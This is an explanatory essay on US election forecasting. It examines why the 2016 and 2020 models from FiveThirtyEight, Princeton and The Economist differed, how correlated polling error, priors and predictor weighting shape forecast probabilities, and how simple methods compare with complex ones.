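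### The 2016 forecasts

Just before the 2016 election, FiveThirtyEight and the Princeton Election Consortium, a site run by Princeton professor Sam Wang, both showed Clinton leading by about 3 points nationally. According to Quanta Magazine (2016), FiveThirtyEight expected her to win 302 electoral votes and Princeton expected 307. Yet FiveThirtyEight gave her a 71% chance of winning, while Princeton gave her at least 99%.

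BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) lists most of the final figures, including those of the forecasting site PredictWise and of PollSavvy, a project by a high school student and his statistics teacher. The last column below gives a rough calculation of the standard deviation of Clinton's lead that would produce each published chance of her winning, assuming every forecaster had her 3 points above the margin she needed.

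| Forecast | Clinton's chance of winning | Implied standard deviation of her lead |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 71–72% | 5.1–5.4 points |
| PollSavvy | 82% | 3.3 points |
| *The New York Times* | 85% | 2.9 points |
| Daily Kos | 88–92% | 2.1–2.6 points |
| PredictWise | 89% | 2.4 points |
| Pierre-Antoine Kremp, for *Slate* | 90% | 2.3 points |
| HuffPost | 98.3% | 1.4 points |
| DeSart and Holbrook | 98.6% | 1.4 points |
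| Princeton | 99% or more | 1.3 points or less |

(FiveThirtyEight published two versions of its model. Daily Kos has a range because Drew Linzer, who built its model, put Trump's chance at about 12%, while BuzzFeed lists 8%.)

The 1.5-point standard deviation for state presidential polls is equivalent to about 3 points in the lead. Some of that error would cancel across states, but forecasters also had to allow for voters changing their minds late. The forecasters at the bottom of the table therefore allowed for less than half the error that polls of a single state had typically shown. Princeton's *Final Projections 2016* (2016) put Clinton's national lead at 4.0 points, plus or minus 0.6. She won the popular vote by 2.1 points, so the projection missed by 1.9 points, more than three times its stated margin.

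The state polls did worse. In Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?*, Linzer reports that his polling averages had Clinton ahead by 2 points in Florida and North Carolina, 5 in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and 7 in Michigan, and that she lost all five states. Across all the states, Trump's margin beat the polls by an average of 5 points. If the error shared across states has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, a miss that large in his favour should happen about once in 17,000 elections. With the 5.4 points implied by FiveThirtyEight's forecast, it should happen about once in six.

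Wang's error was in how he combined the states' uncertainties, not in his individual state calls. He got 46 states and Washington, D.C., right, more than anyone else BuzzFeed graded, while FiveThirtyEight got 45.

### Three states at once

Trump needed several upsets to win, so his chance depended heavily on whether they would come together. Chance's *Epic Fail?* gives FiveThirtyEight's final probabilities for three states that decided the election: 21.1% in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. If the states were independent, his chance of winning all three would be

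0.211 × 0.230 × 0.165 = 0.008

or less than 1%. If every pair had a correlation of 0.8, a joint normal distribution with the same three probabilities would give about 10%. If an upset in the least likely state guaranteed the other two, the answer would be 16.5%. The modeller can therefore change the chance of a sweep twentyfold without touching any state's own odds.

FiveThirtyEight simulated a polling error common to the whole country, and others that affected particular regions or groups of voters. It gave the example of Clinton underperforming throughout the Midwest. It identified her weak polling there as the main reason her Electoral College lead was fragile, since the results in those states were highly correlated.

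The shape of the curve mattered less than its width. Replacing the normal curve with a *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same scale would lower a 99% chance to 96%, and a 71% chance to about 70%. Fatter tails would have made the most confident forecasts somewhat less extreme but could not have brought them near FiveThirtyEight's.

### What the confident forecasters said afterwards

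BuzzFeed quotes Wang's explanation: "I did not correctly estimate the size of the correlated error". He said he was wrong by a factor of five. A 99% chance of winning means that the candidate's expected result is 2.33 standard deviations above the threshold for winning. If the standard deviation is five times larger, that margin shrinks to 0.47 standard deviations and the chance of winning falls to 68%. Starting from 99.9%, the chance falls to 73%. Correcting that one assumption would have put Wang's forecast very close to FiveThirtyEight's.

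Natalie Jackson, who built HuffPost's model, gave a similar account in an article for the Center for Politics. Her forecast rose from 84% at the start of October to a final 98%, even though some polls showed the race tightening. Most of the uncertainty in her model depended on the number of days left, so it shrank as the election approached. She had left out other sources of error because she considered them subjective, which amounted to assuming they were close to zero. Jackson concluded that forecasters who insist on using data without judgment will underestimate error.

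Linzer, who was less self-critical, argued that no reasonable model based on polls could have favoured Trump. That is fair, because no poll-based forecast did. He also reran his model without the two firms that had supplied 29% of its state polls, and the results barely changed, so the error was not confined to a few bad pollsters. But a model can favour the wrong candidate and still give the other a sensible chance of winning. Linzer accepted that the many undecided voters should have made most forecasters, including himself, less certain.

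Nautilus published the objection that small changes in the assumed correlated error move the odds so much that a single published probability is misleading. This applies to FiveThirtyEight too. In the rough calculation above, raising the standard deviation from 2 to 3 points lowers Clinton's chance from 93% to 84%, and nobody could have confidently said which was right. This uncertainty is a good reason to publish a range, but some choices were still better supported than others, since past polling errors already gave reason to doubt a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

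### Moving the assumptions in *The Economist*'s model

In the August 2026 version of their study, Han and colleagues tested these choices by running *The Economist*'s full forecasting model on the 2016 election, stopping 14 days before the vote. The model's prior for polling bias is usually centred on zero. They gradually moved that centre in each party's favour, by up to about 1 point of vote share in a close race.

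A one-point change is smaller than the polls' actual miss that year, but it noticeably changed the forecasts for Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin and moved many electoral votes. Han and colleagues conclude that a headline forecast such as an 80% chance of a Democratic victory depends heavily on the choice of zero. By the formula in the first section, a one-point drop in a candidate's expected vote lowers an 80% chance of winning to 67% if the standard deviation is 2.5 points, or to 57% if it is 1.5.

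Han and colleagues also found that all the states moved in the same direction, but those with more Democratic fundamentals moved less, which the model's builders had not intended. The researchers attribute this asymmetry to the model using the fundamentals to distribute a bias it could not detect. Part of the pattern may come from measuring relative changes in the Democratic share, because a uniform shift in log-odds produces a relative change about 50% larger in a state at 40% than in one at 60%.

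Han and colleagues then changed how the states move together. The model's correlation matrix is a weighted average of two others. The first reflects similarities in the states' populations and past votes, and the second gives every pair of states the same correlation. The model's builders had given the first a weight of 0.75, a rule of thumb that no one had systematically tested. Han and colleagues varied this weight from 0.51, which makes the states move more uniformly, to 0.99, which makes them move mostly in demographic clusters.

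The weight also affected parts of the model unrelated to geography. With less uniform movement, the model attributed more of the gap between polls and fundamentals to interview methods and the type of voter sampled. It discards those effects when it forecasts the vote, so it could also discard a real change in opinion.

In their last exercise, they added an imaginary poll of 800 people to each state in turn, this time 60 days before the election. Each poll was 5 points better for the trailing candidate than the state's forecast. A poll changed its own state's forecast most when that state was strongly correlated with many others, and more of the change carried over to the other states' forecasts.

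A poll of 800 people has a sampling error of about 1.8 points, so sampling alone would rarely produce a 5-point surprise. Real polls also have other errors, which make a surprise of that size less unusual. Correlations between states help a forecast when such a poll picks up a national change, but they also spread the effects of a bad poll to other states.

### When uniform movement narrows the forecast

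Han and colleagues found that more uniform correlation concentrated the distribution of electoral votes, while clustered movement gave it fatter tails. This looks like the reverse of the 2016 lesson. The variance of a total is

sum of the variances + 2 × (sum of the covariances between pairs)

so positive correlation should widen it. The formula holds all the individual variances fixed, however, and they don't stay fixed once polls arrive.

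In a hypothetical example, ten equally large states each have a standard deviation of 3 points around their expected vote. Each state's movement is the sum of a swing common to all ten and a separate movement of its own. If the correlation between any two states' movements is ρ, the common swing accounts for a fraction ρ of each state's variance. The polls in this example measure the common swing exactly but provide no information about the separate movements.

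| Correlation between states | Uncertainty in the ten-state average before polls | Uncertainty after polls reveal the common swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.9 | 2.9 points | 0.3 points |

Higher correlation between states makes the average less certain before the polls and more certain afterwards, because polls measure a common swing well, though not exactly if they share an error. But Han and colleagues changed only the correlations in opinion and in the fundamentals' errors, not the separate matrix for polling bias. The overconfident forecasters of 2016 had underestimated the correlation in polling bias.

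Rescaling can have a similar effect. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (Gelman, 2020) explains that modellers who aim for a given national uncertainty can use smaller state variances if the correlations between states are higher. For the ten states to give a national standard deviation of 2 points, each state needs a standard deviation of 2.7 points if the correlation is 0.5, but only 2.1 if it is 0.9. Han and colleagues also rescale their matrices after mixing them, which may explain part of their result.

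Electoral votes come in blocks. If the states swing together, they change hands in nearly the same order in every simulation, so most simulations produce one of a small number of electoral vote totals. The distribution then has a few tall spikes, though it can still be wide. If the states move separately, many more combinations occur and the distribution is smoother.

Correlation between states can make a forecast more or less confident. Raising the correlation in polling error usually widens the forecast range of electoral votes if each state's uncertainty stays the same. Raising the correlation in opinion can narrow that range when there are plenty of polls.

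### The 2020 dispute over unlikely outcomes

FiveThirtyEight's caution had served it well in 2016, but in 2020 Gelman argued that it had added uncertainty to the wrong part of its model. Its published scenarios included one in which Biden won every state except New Jersey. In the rare simulations in which Trump carried California, he won the election only about 60% of the time. Gelman suspected that these results came from large independent errors that FiveThirtyEight had added to each state.

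He then found a file of 40,000 simulations on FiveThirtyEight's website and calculated how Trump's chances in one state changed if he won another.

| If Trump wins | His chance in | When he loses the first state | When he wins it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Pennsylvania | 6% | 61% |
| New Jersey | Pennsylvania | 13% | 39% |
| New Jersey | Alaska | 80% | 58% |
| Washington | Mississippi | 90% | 31% |

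The top row is what one would expect of two similar swing states, which had a correlation of 0.81. The bottom two rows are strange because a Trump win in a safe Democratic state makes him less likely to win a Republican one. Washington and Mississippi had a correlation of −0.42. Trump won New Jersey in roughly 400 simulations, or about 1%, which is too many for chance to explain the drop from 80% to 58% in Alaska.

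Gelman argued that state forecasts go wrong mainly because the polls are off or opinion swings late, and both usually affect many states in the same direction. Washington and Mississippi have very different voters, but a Trump win in Washington would have suggested a national surge that also helped him in Mississippi. FiveThirtyEight's low correlations between states could also explain its odd results in safe states. Independent errors cancel in the national total, so the model would have needed very large state errors to reach a reasonable level of national uncertainty.

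Nate Silver replied that the correlations came from detailed data on voters, and that his critics would have known this if they had read his methodology. He called their points "more debatable than wrong" and defended the general approach. Some of Gelman's readers sided with Silver. One argued that an upset too large for any plausible national swing to explain probably has a local cause, so a forecaster shouldn't infer much from it about other states.

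That argument supports weak correlations for extreme results, but not strongly negative ones. A realignment could win Trump Washington and cost him Mississippi if he gained one group of voters by losing another, but there is little reason to think this would be the usual explanation for an upset. Gelman had the stronger argument about these state pairs, though the flaw may not have distorted FiveThirtyEight's national odds much, because the large state errors compensated for the low correlations.

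*The Economist*'s model had the opposite weakness. In October 2020 it gave Biden a 95% chance of winning the Electoral College and a more than 99% chance of winning the popular vote. Its 95% interval for his vote share ran from 51.5% to 57.5%, which put a tie about three standard deviations from the centre. With that lead, his chance of winning the popular vote would be 99.9% under a normal distribution but 98% under a *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom.

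The team had tried the *t* distribution that summer, when Biden's chance was around 85%, and kept the normal curve because the choice made little difference. Gelman later thought they should have switched, since the choice would matter more if Biden's lead held. They could have anticipated this by simulating a few more months of steady polls. Biden won 52.3% of the two-party vote, inside the interval but about 2 points below its centre.

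The two models also differed in states with few polls. FiveThirtyEight gave Biden a 6% chance of winning South Dakota, and *The Economist* gave him less than 1%. *The Economist*'s model relied on national polls and the state's usual position relative to the country, while FiveThirtyEight's allowed for that position to change. Gelman thought FiveThirtyEight's intervals were too wide, but he also found it suspicious that his own were about as narrow in Vermont as in Florida.

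Election results can hardly settle which assumptions about polling error and states moving together are better. In *How to think about extremely unlikely events*, Morris, Heidemanns and Gelman admitted that they had criticised FiveThirtyEight's model more than their own, and that nobody can run an election 40,000 times to see which model is better. A model's simulations can still reveal assumptions that its builders would reject if they noticed them.

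### Whether to expect the same miss again

If polls overstated one party's support last time, a forecaster could assume they will do so again. Han and colleagues recommend allowing for a polling bias that isn't centred on zero and using information from earlier elections. The simplest version of this idea is to subtract the last presidential election's polling error from this year's polls.

The table applies that rule to recent elections, using Tierney and Volfovsky's estimate of about 2 points for 2016 and 2020. For midterms, the result is the error in national polls of the House vote.

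| Election | What the rule expects | What happened | Did the correction help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Republicans overstated, as in 2012 | Democrats overstated by about 2 points | No |
| 2018 | Democrats overstated by about 2 points | Miss of less than 1 point | No |
| 2020 | Democrats overstated by about 2 points | Democrats overstated by about 2 points | Yes |
| 2022 | Democrats overstated by about 2 points | Miss of less than 1 point | No |
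| 2024 | Democrats overstated by about 2 points | Democrats overstated by a little over 1 point | Yes |

The rule improved the forecast in two elections out of five. It got the direction right in two of the three presidential elections, but random guessing would do at least that well half the time. In 2016 it would have made Clinton look even stronger. This is weak support for a full correction, though five elections are too few to rule out that a smaller one would help.

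Pollsters have a strong incentive to fix a known bias, so an error in one election may not recur in the next. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found no lasting bias toward either party between 1998 and 2014. But pollsters changed their methods after 2016 and still overstated Democrats in 2020. If Trump's supporters are less willing to answer surveys, and weighting by age or education doesn't correct for it, the error could return whenever he is on the ballot. That would fit the large errors in his three elections and the small ones in the two midterms. However, this explanation was chosen after the results were known, and a forecaster in 2016 could not have used it.

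A partial correction is easier to defend. Suppose that polling errors in successive presidential elections have a correlation of 0.5, and that the last polls overstated Democrats by 2 points. The expected error in the next election is then 1 point in the Democrats' favour. Even if that correlation is right, knowing the last error only multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 − 0.5²), which reduces it from 2 points to 1.7. The correction would move the centre of the forecast by a point, enough to change the favourite in a close race, but the forecaster would still have to allow for nearly as much shared error as before.

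## Whether fewer assumptions make a better forecast

A forecaster who drops one assumption from a model usually relies more heavily on another. Any assumption can be wrong, which is a reason to make as few as possible, but "fewer assumptions" can mean several things.

| What the forecaster leaves out | What the forecast then relies on |
|---|---|
| Some of the predictors | The missing conditions having little effect on the vote |
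| Fitted weights, so that all predictors count equally | The predictors being about equally important |
| The fundamentals | The polls' shared error averaging zero, and some rule for how opinion will move |
| A narrow prior | The polls being the better guide |
| A formula for the errors, such as the normal curve | The next miss resembling past misses |

The last row describes a forecaster who uses the record of past misses directly. If the next miss is equally likely to take any place in the ranking by size, the chance that it will be larger than all 20 previous ones is 1 in 21, or about 5%. The record gives no information about how much larger it could be. So this forecaster can't say whether a candidate whose deficit is larger than any past miss has a 4% or a 0.1% chance of winning.

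A model can be simple in one respect and complex in another. Reuning and Dooley compared nine models of the 2024 election. Race to the WH used ten economic variables but no correlation between states. Decision Desk HQ left out the economy but grouped the states into ten regions whose errors moved together. The Princeton Election Consortium used neither economic variables nor correlations between states. Leaving out the correlations is itself a strong assumption, because the states' errors are then independent unless the model includes a shared error in some other way.

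### The cost of estimating more coefficients

Statisticians usually explain the appeal of small models by splitting the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + unavoidable noise

Bias is the systematic error that comes from leaving out something important. Variance measures how much the forecast would change if the past elections had turned out slightly differently. Adding a predictor can reduce bias, but it always adds another coefficient to estimate, which increases variance.

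For least squares with normally distributed predictors, one can calculate the cost exactly. With *n* past elections and *p* predictors,

expected squared prediction error = σ² × (*n* + 1)(*n* − 2) / [*n*(*n* − *p* − 2)]

Here σ² is the residual variance, the part of the variation in the vote that the predictors would not explain even if the forecaster knew their coefficients exactly. The table uses 20 elections. The third column assumes that σ is 2 points, and the last column shows how small σ would have to be for the model to predict as well as one with three predictors.

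| Predictors | Factor multiplying σ² | Typical forecast error if σ is 2 points | σ needed to match three predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 3 | 1.26 | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 1.45 | 2.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 8 | 1.89 | 2.7 points | 1.6 points |
| 12 | 3.15 | 3.5 points | 1.3 points |

Going from three predictors to eight raises the factor from 1.26 to 1.89, so the five extra predictors must cut the residual variance by a third just to keep the forecast error from growing. With 100 elections, they would only need to cut it by about 5%.

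Because of overfitting, the fit to past elections is a poor guide to whether added predictors have improved the forecast. Adding five useless predictors to a three-predictor equation reduces the squared errors in the 20 past elections by 31% on average, which looks like almost enough improvement to offset the error from estimating five more coefficients.

Forecasters can keep many predictors and still limit the variance by pulling the coefficients toward zero or toward one another. According to Reuning and Dooley, *The Economist* pulls them toward zero and chooses how strongly by testing how well the model predicts past elections left out of the fitting. Counting predictors is therefore a poor way to judge how much a model has had to learn from the data.

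### Weighting every predictor equally

A forecaster can avoid estimating separate coefficients by giving every predictor the same weight. This takes a few steps. Subtract each predictor's historical average and divide by its standard deviation, so that growth and approval are on the same scale. Reverse any predictor that hurts the incumbent party, such as unemployment. Then add them all up and use the total as the only predictor:

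vote = *a* + *b* × (sum of the standardised predictors)

However many predictors go into the sum, the regression estimates only *a* and *b*.

Cuzán and Bundrick (2009), in *Predicting presidential elections with equally weighted regressors*, tried equal weights on Ray Fair's equation and the fiscal model, and the equal-weight versions predicted at least as well out of sample. Graefe, Green and Armstrong (2019), in *Accuracy gains from conservative forecasting*, ran a much larger test on 19 published regression models from ten countries, including eight models for US presidential elections. The typical model had three predictors and data on 16 elections, and forecasters use such models many months before an election. For each election, the researchers re-estimated the model from all the others, predicted the result and measured the error in vote share (or, for Japan, seat share). They did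 not score probabilities.

They adjusted the coefficients in two ways. Damping shrinks them toward zero, while equalising moves them toward a common value.

| Size of the adjustment | Average error after damping | Average error after equalising |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% lower | 3% lower |
| 50% | 15% higher | 7% lower |
| 100% | 62% higher | 6% lower |

A fully damped model gives its predictors no weight and forecasts the historical average every time. Its much larger errors are good evidence that the fundamentals help predict election results. But replacing the fitted weights with equal ones did not make forecasts less accurate on average, so the fitted weights apparently contained little reliable information about which predictors matter most.

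The biggest gain came from using more predictors. Graefe and colleagues put all 24 variables from the eight US models into one equal-weight sum and tested it on the 15 elections from 1956 to 2012. It missed the vote share by 1.32 points on average, compared with 2.30 for the typical model and 1.76 for the best one, Abramowitz's. Least squares could not have estimated 24 separate coefficients from so few elections.

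That result probably makes the 24-variable sum look more accurate than it is. The variables came from models whose builders had often revised them after a bad forecast, so many of the election results in the test had already influenced the choice of variables. Graefe and colleagues also reversed any variable that was negatively correlated with the vote, apparently using all the elections, including the one they were predicting. They argue that the true gains should be larger, because their test favours regression by letting the original models learn from later elections. That may be true when comparing weights within a single model, but the 24-variable sum also benefited from hindsight.

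Equal weighting is also a strong assumption. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, describes it as an extreme prior. If each coefficient is a common value multiplied by its own adjustment, and the adjustments have a prior centred on 1, then equal weighting sets that prior's standard deviation to zero. The post suggests about 0.2 instead, which would let the data separate the coefficients a little, though its author had not tried it. In the 19-model test, going half or somewhat more of the way to equal weights did slightly better than going all the way, which fits this suggestion.

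### Simple methods outside elections

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) provides the broadest evidence for simplicity. It reviewed 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. The simple method was better or about as good in 81 comparisons, and in the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had 27% more error on average.

Few of these comparisons involve elections. Most cover forecasts of things like sales, populations, air traffic and economic series, up to a few years ahead, and they mainly measure how far a single-number forecast was from the actual result. The 27% therefore doesn't measure error in vote share or the accuracy of probabilities, and there is no good reason to expect the same figure for an election model.

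Green and Armstrong also call a method simple if the people using the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has. By that definition the 24-variable sum is simple, and they cite an earlier, 27-variable version of it as evidence for simplicity. Bayesian methods are complex by the same definition, even with few parameters. The review supports methods that people can explain more than it supports methods with few inputs.

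Some of the effects are larger than estimation error can explain. In one study of television audiences, a regression with one predictor and 34 past observations had 37% less error than two larger regressions, one of which used three predictors. By the formula above, the two extra coefficients in the three-predictor regression should add only about 3% to the typical error. The test covered only 12 programmes, so luck could easily account for much of the remaining difference.

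The gap between simple and complex methods also narrowed over a series of open forecasting competitions. The simplest methods had 34% less error than the complex ones in the first competition, 27% less in the second, and only about 1% less in the third. Green and Armstrong suggest that contestants had learned from the earlier results and entered fewer of the complex methods that had failed badly. If so, how much error complexity adds on average depends heavily on which complex methods are included. Green and Armstrong describe their assessment as crude and do not claim that it is comprehensive.

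### A flat prior is still a prior

A forecaster who distrusts the fundamentals can use a flat prior, which gives every vote share from 0% to 100% the same probability. This prior is less neutral than it sounds, because it puts 76% of the probability on a candidate getting less than 38% or more than 62% of the two-party vote, and no major-party nominee has had a share that low or that high since 1948.

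A prior that is flat on vote share is not flat on log-odds, the scale many election models use. A prior that is flat on vote share from 1% to 99% gives about a 10% chance of a result between 45% and 55%. A prior that is flat on log-odds over the same range gives only a 4% chance. The forecaster has to choose a scale, so even a flat prior includes an assumption about the vote.

Flat priors can also combine into a definite opinion. Suppose a forecaster gives a party's vote share in each of 50 equally large states its own independent flat prior. The standard deviation is 29 points in each state but only 4 points in the national average, because high results in some states tend to offset low results in others. A forecaster who claims to know nothing about any state is therefore 95% sure that each party will get between 42% and 58% nationally.

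The choice of prior matters little when there are plenty of late polls, because they outweigh any wide prior. It matters more in the summer. Michael Dukakis's 17-point lead in the summer of 1988 corresponds to about 58.5% of the two-party vote. If summer polls miss a candidate's final share by a standard deviation of 6 points, a flat prior gives him a 92% chance of winning the popular vote. A prior centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points lowers that to 74%. He lost. One election can't show that 74% was the right figure, but leads of that size have seldom lasted until November, and a flat prior leaves that history out.

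### Where opinion will go next

A model without fundamentals must still project today's polls forward to Election Day. Suppose a candidate averaged 51% over the summer but fell to 49% in September, and the forecast has a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

| What opinion does next | Expected vote | Chance of winning the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Falls another point | 48% | 21% |
| Stays where it is | 49% | 34% |
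| Recovers half the loss | 50% | 50% |
| Returns to the summer average | 51% | 66% |

All four forecasts use only polls, yet the candidate can be a clear underdog or a clear favourite.

Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium chose the return to the summer average. His reasoning was that campaigns tend to push opinion toward a natural endpoint, so the average over several months can be a better guide than the latest polls. In a simple version of this idea,

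tomorrow's support = today's support + *k* × (summer average − today's support) + a random step

If *k* is 0.02, opinion should close half the gap to the average in about 34 days. The pull toward the average also limits how far opinion can drift. With random steps of 0.3 points a day, a plain random walk has a standard deviation of 3 points after 100 days, and adding the pull reduces it to 1.5. Assuming this pull therefore changes both the centre and the width of the forecast, much as a prior based on the economy would.

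The Princeton Election Consortium (2014) argued that a fundamentals model supported its approach to forecasting that year's Senate elections. As of September 9, its long-range forecast, based on polls since June, was that Democrats and allied independents would hold 50.3 seats, plus or minus 0.7. A model by the political scientists Ben Highton, John Sides and Eric McGhee predicted 50. One reader found it bizarre that the Consortium's Sam Wang, who had argued against using fundamentals, would cite this as support, and pointed out that Wang dropped his starting assumption five weeks before the election. Wang replied that he was claiming only that the assumption was more reasonable than critics had suggested.

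Another reader defended him, arguing that polls already reflect the fundamentals, so a model that adds them risks counting the same information twice. This is a fair warning about models that treat errors in the two as independent. But the Democrats and their allies ended up with 46 seats, at least four below both forecasts. The drift assumption was not the only problem, because state polls had also overstated support for Democrats that year. Still, the close agreement between the two forecasts had been very little evidence of how accurate either was.

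### Polls-only and polls-plus in 2016

In 2016, FiveThirtyEight published one forecast based only on polls and another, called polls-plus, that added economic conditions. Both used the same polls, so any difference between the forecasts came from the models. *FiveThirtyEight's polling data for the US Presidential election* (2016), a blog post about the site's data file, reports that the file contained 3,067 polls, each listed once for each forecast and once for an estimate of how people would vote that day.

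FiveThirtyEight's polls-only and polls-plus models gave nearly the same final forecast in 2016. BuzzFeed News lists Donald Trump's chances as 29% in polls-only and 28% in polls-plus, which give Brier scores of 0.50 and 0.52. That difference is too small to show which model was better. The fundamentals have little weight left on the eve of an election, so the final forecasts are a poor test of whether they help. Even the polls-only model relied on history for its allowance for error, and that allowance separated FiveThirtyEight from the overconfident polls-only forecasts that year.

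The ranking could also depend on the scoring rule. When BuzzFeed graded forecasts of 32 Senate races, polls-plus narrowly beat *The New York Times* on Brier scores. The *Times* did better on a logarithmic score, which penalises misplaced confidence more heavily, because polls-plus had been too sure that the Democrat Russ Feingold would win in Wisconsin.

An earlier comparison is more informative, though it covers vote share instead of probability. From late July to the first debate in September, the median polls-plus forecast missed Hillary Clinton's two-party share by 1.3 points, according to the Center for Politics. The final polls had the same error, even though they came weeks later. Five of the ten political science forecasts had smaller errors. But without the polls-only median for the same weeks, one can't tell how much of the polls-plus forecast's accuracy came from the fundamentals.

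Polls made the early forecast worse in Drew Linzer's 2016 model. Votamatic reports that in May the model's fundamentals baseline gave Clinton a 35% chance of winning. Polls raised this to 65% by July and later to 96%. Since she lost, the three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.12, 0.42 and 0.92, where lower is better. But this is only one election in which the polls were wrong, and the fundamentals may have been right by luck.

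### Plain averages against full models

The simplest forecast is an unadjusted average of the latest polls. Political Wire (2016) quotes FiveThirtyEight's Harry Enten on how accurate this was in the final week of two campaigns. In 2008 the national average had Barack Obama ahead by 7.6 points, and he won by 7.3, an error of 0.3 points. In 2012 it had him ahead by 1.2 points, and he won by 3.9, an error of 2.7 points.

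State polls gave a better picture in 2012. *2012 election predictions* lists the final forecasts side by side:

| Forecast | Obama's chance of winning | Electoral votes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's poll aggregate | 100% | 303 | 0.000 |
| Linzer | 99% | 332 | 0.000 |
| Simon Jackman | 91.4% | 332 | 0.007 |
| Nate Silver | 90.9% | 313 | 0.008 |
| Result | | 332 | |

Wang's forecast needed the fewest adjustments. It has the best Brier score, but only because it was the most certain about an event that happened. His electoral vote forecast was off by 29, the number of electoral votes in Florida, which Obama won by less than a point. The other forecasters' extra assumptions made little difference on election eve.

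In *Origins of Presidential poll aggregation*, Wang suggests that one reason to rely on state polls is that states are easier to sample, because their populations are less varied than the country's. In 2000, the final national polls had George W. Bush ahead by an average of 2.5 points, but Al Gore won the popular vote by 0.5. Wang's reasoning is also an assumption about polling error, and it failed in 2016, when state polls had much larger errors than national ones.

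Which method looks better can depend on how the error is measured. The final RealClearPolitics average for 2016 gave Clinton 45.4% and Trump 42.2%, with the rest undecided or backing other candidates. That is almost 3 points below Clinton's actual share and about 4 below Trump's. FiveThirtyEight assigned the undecided voters to candidates and missed Clinton's share by 0.4 points. When only the two main candidates are counted, though, the plain average gave her 51.8%, within a point of the 51.1% she received. LSE (2016) found that political science models came closest on that measure, even though they were published months earlier.

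Over a longer period, polls and models look about equally good. *Assessing the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election Popular Vote Forecasts* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the last 100 days of the campaigns from 1992 to 2012, polls missed the popular vote by an average of 2.6 points and econometric models by 2.4. With only six elections, a gap of 0.2 points means very little. The polls' average error also combines early polls with late ones, which are much more accurate.

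An even simpler method is to start from the previous election. *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election* (2020) points out that adding 2 percentage points to Clinton's 2016 vote in every state would have predicted the 2020 result about as well as *The Economist*'s full model. A reader suggested that this works because polarisation has fixed most of each state's partisan lean.

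However, nobody knew before the election that 2 points was the right amount to add. *The Economist*'s final forecast had Joe Biden winning about 54.5% of the two-party vote, which would have meant adding more than 3 points to Clinton's share. The comparison therefore tests how the model spread a national swing across the states, and its elaborate structure added little there. A uniform swing is also a very strong assumption about state correlation, since it moves every state by the same amount. It would have wrongly given Florida and North Carolina to Biden and Georgia to Trump.

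The same idea did badly in 2016. A forecaster who repeated the 2012 map with certainty would have got six of 51 contests wrong, for a Brier score of 0.12. Most well-known forecasts made on the eve of the election scored between 0.07 and 0.08.

### A polls-only model with hundreds of parameters

Leaving out the fundamentals doesn't necessarily make a model small. Branstetter, Chian and colleagues (2024), in *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts*, tested one that borrows its equations from the study of infectious diseases. It divides each state's voters into Democratic, Republican and undecided compartments. Committed voters become undecided at a steady rate, and undecided voters "catch" a preference from committed ones, including those in other states. For Democratic support *D* in state *i*, the equation is

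d*D*ᵢ/d*t* = −γᵢ*D*ᵢ + *U*ᵢ Σⱼ βᵢⱼ (*N*ⱼ/*N*) *D*ⱼ

where *U*ᵢ is the undecided fraction, γᵢ is the rate at which Democrats become undecided, βᵢⱼ is the rate of transmission from state *j*, and *N*ⱼ/*N* is that state's share of the voting-age population. Republicans have an equation of the same form.

The basic version treats all pollsters alike. Branstetter and colleagues average each state's polls by month, choose the rates that best reproduce those averages, and run 10,000 simulations with random noise. They group each party's safe states into a single "superstate" to reduce the number of rates, but ten swing states and two superstates would still need 312. Only 168 monthly averages would be available to fit them by July, and 264 by Election Day. The polls can't determine that many rates separately, although different sets of rates may give similar forecasts.

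The equations also contain an assumption about drift, because the fitted rates determine where opinion goes after the last poll. Every simulation starts on January 1, whatever the date of the forecast, so noise builds up over as many days in a July forecast as in a November one. The model therefore has no direct way to reduce the forecast's uncertainty as the election approaches.

Branstetter and colleagues tested the model on the presidential elections from 2004 to 2020 and the Senate and governor's races from 2012 to 2022, monthly from July to the day before the vote. They scored its predicted leads in swing states and its probabilities in all states. About a month before the presidential elections, the average miss in a swing state's lead was 2.2 points in 2004 and 2012, 4.3 in 2020, 5.4 in 2016 and 6.4 in 2008. The average over the five elections was 4.1 points, or about 2 points of vote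 share.

The model's errors were smallest in the three years when the sitting president was running, which the researchers take as a sign that incumbency matters. If the errors were unrelated to incumbency, those three years would still have the smallest errors one time in ten.

How the simpler model compares with FiveThirtyEight's depends on the score used. In the 2020 presidential race, FiveThirtyEight's forecasts of swing-state leads were about 1.2 points more accurate, but the two models had similar Brier scores. In Senate races, the simpler model was less accurate than FiveThirtyEight's in 2020 and 2022, though not in 2018.

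Branstetter and colleagues then added the assumption that pollsters' past leanings would persist. They calculated how far each pollster had leaned toward either party in earlier elections and corrected its new polls accordingly. The correction reduced the average miss in the 2020 presidential race by about 1.8 points and made the model 0.64 points more accurate than FiveThirtyEight across the five monthly forecasts. It made little difference in 2012 or 2016, and it made the 2014 Senate forecasts almost 2 points worse. In Nevada in 2020, it added more than 4 points to the late error.

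The extra assumption improved forecasts when polls missed in the same direction as before and worsened them when they didn't. The correction used only data from past elections, as a real forecaster would have to, but the researchers designed it after seeing the 2020 polls miss in the same direction as those of 2016. Its success in 2020 is therefore weaker evidence than the success of a forecast published in advance.

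### When polls are scarce or early

Most of these comparisons come from presidential races with hundreds of polls. In a swing state without any polls, the compartmental model can only forecast a 50–50 race, even if one party has won there for decades. A forecaster who uses past results can do much better.

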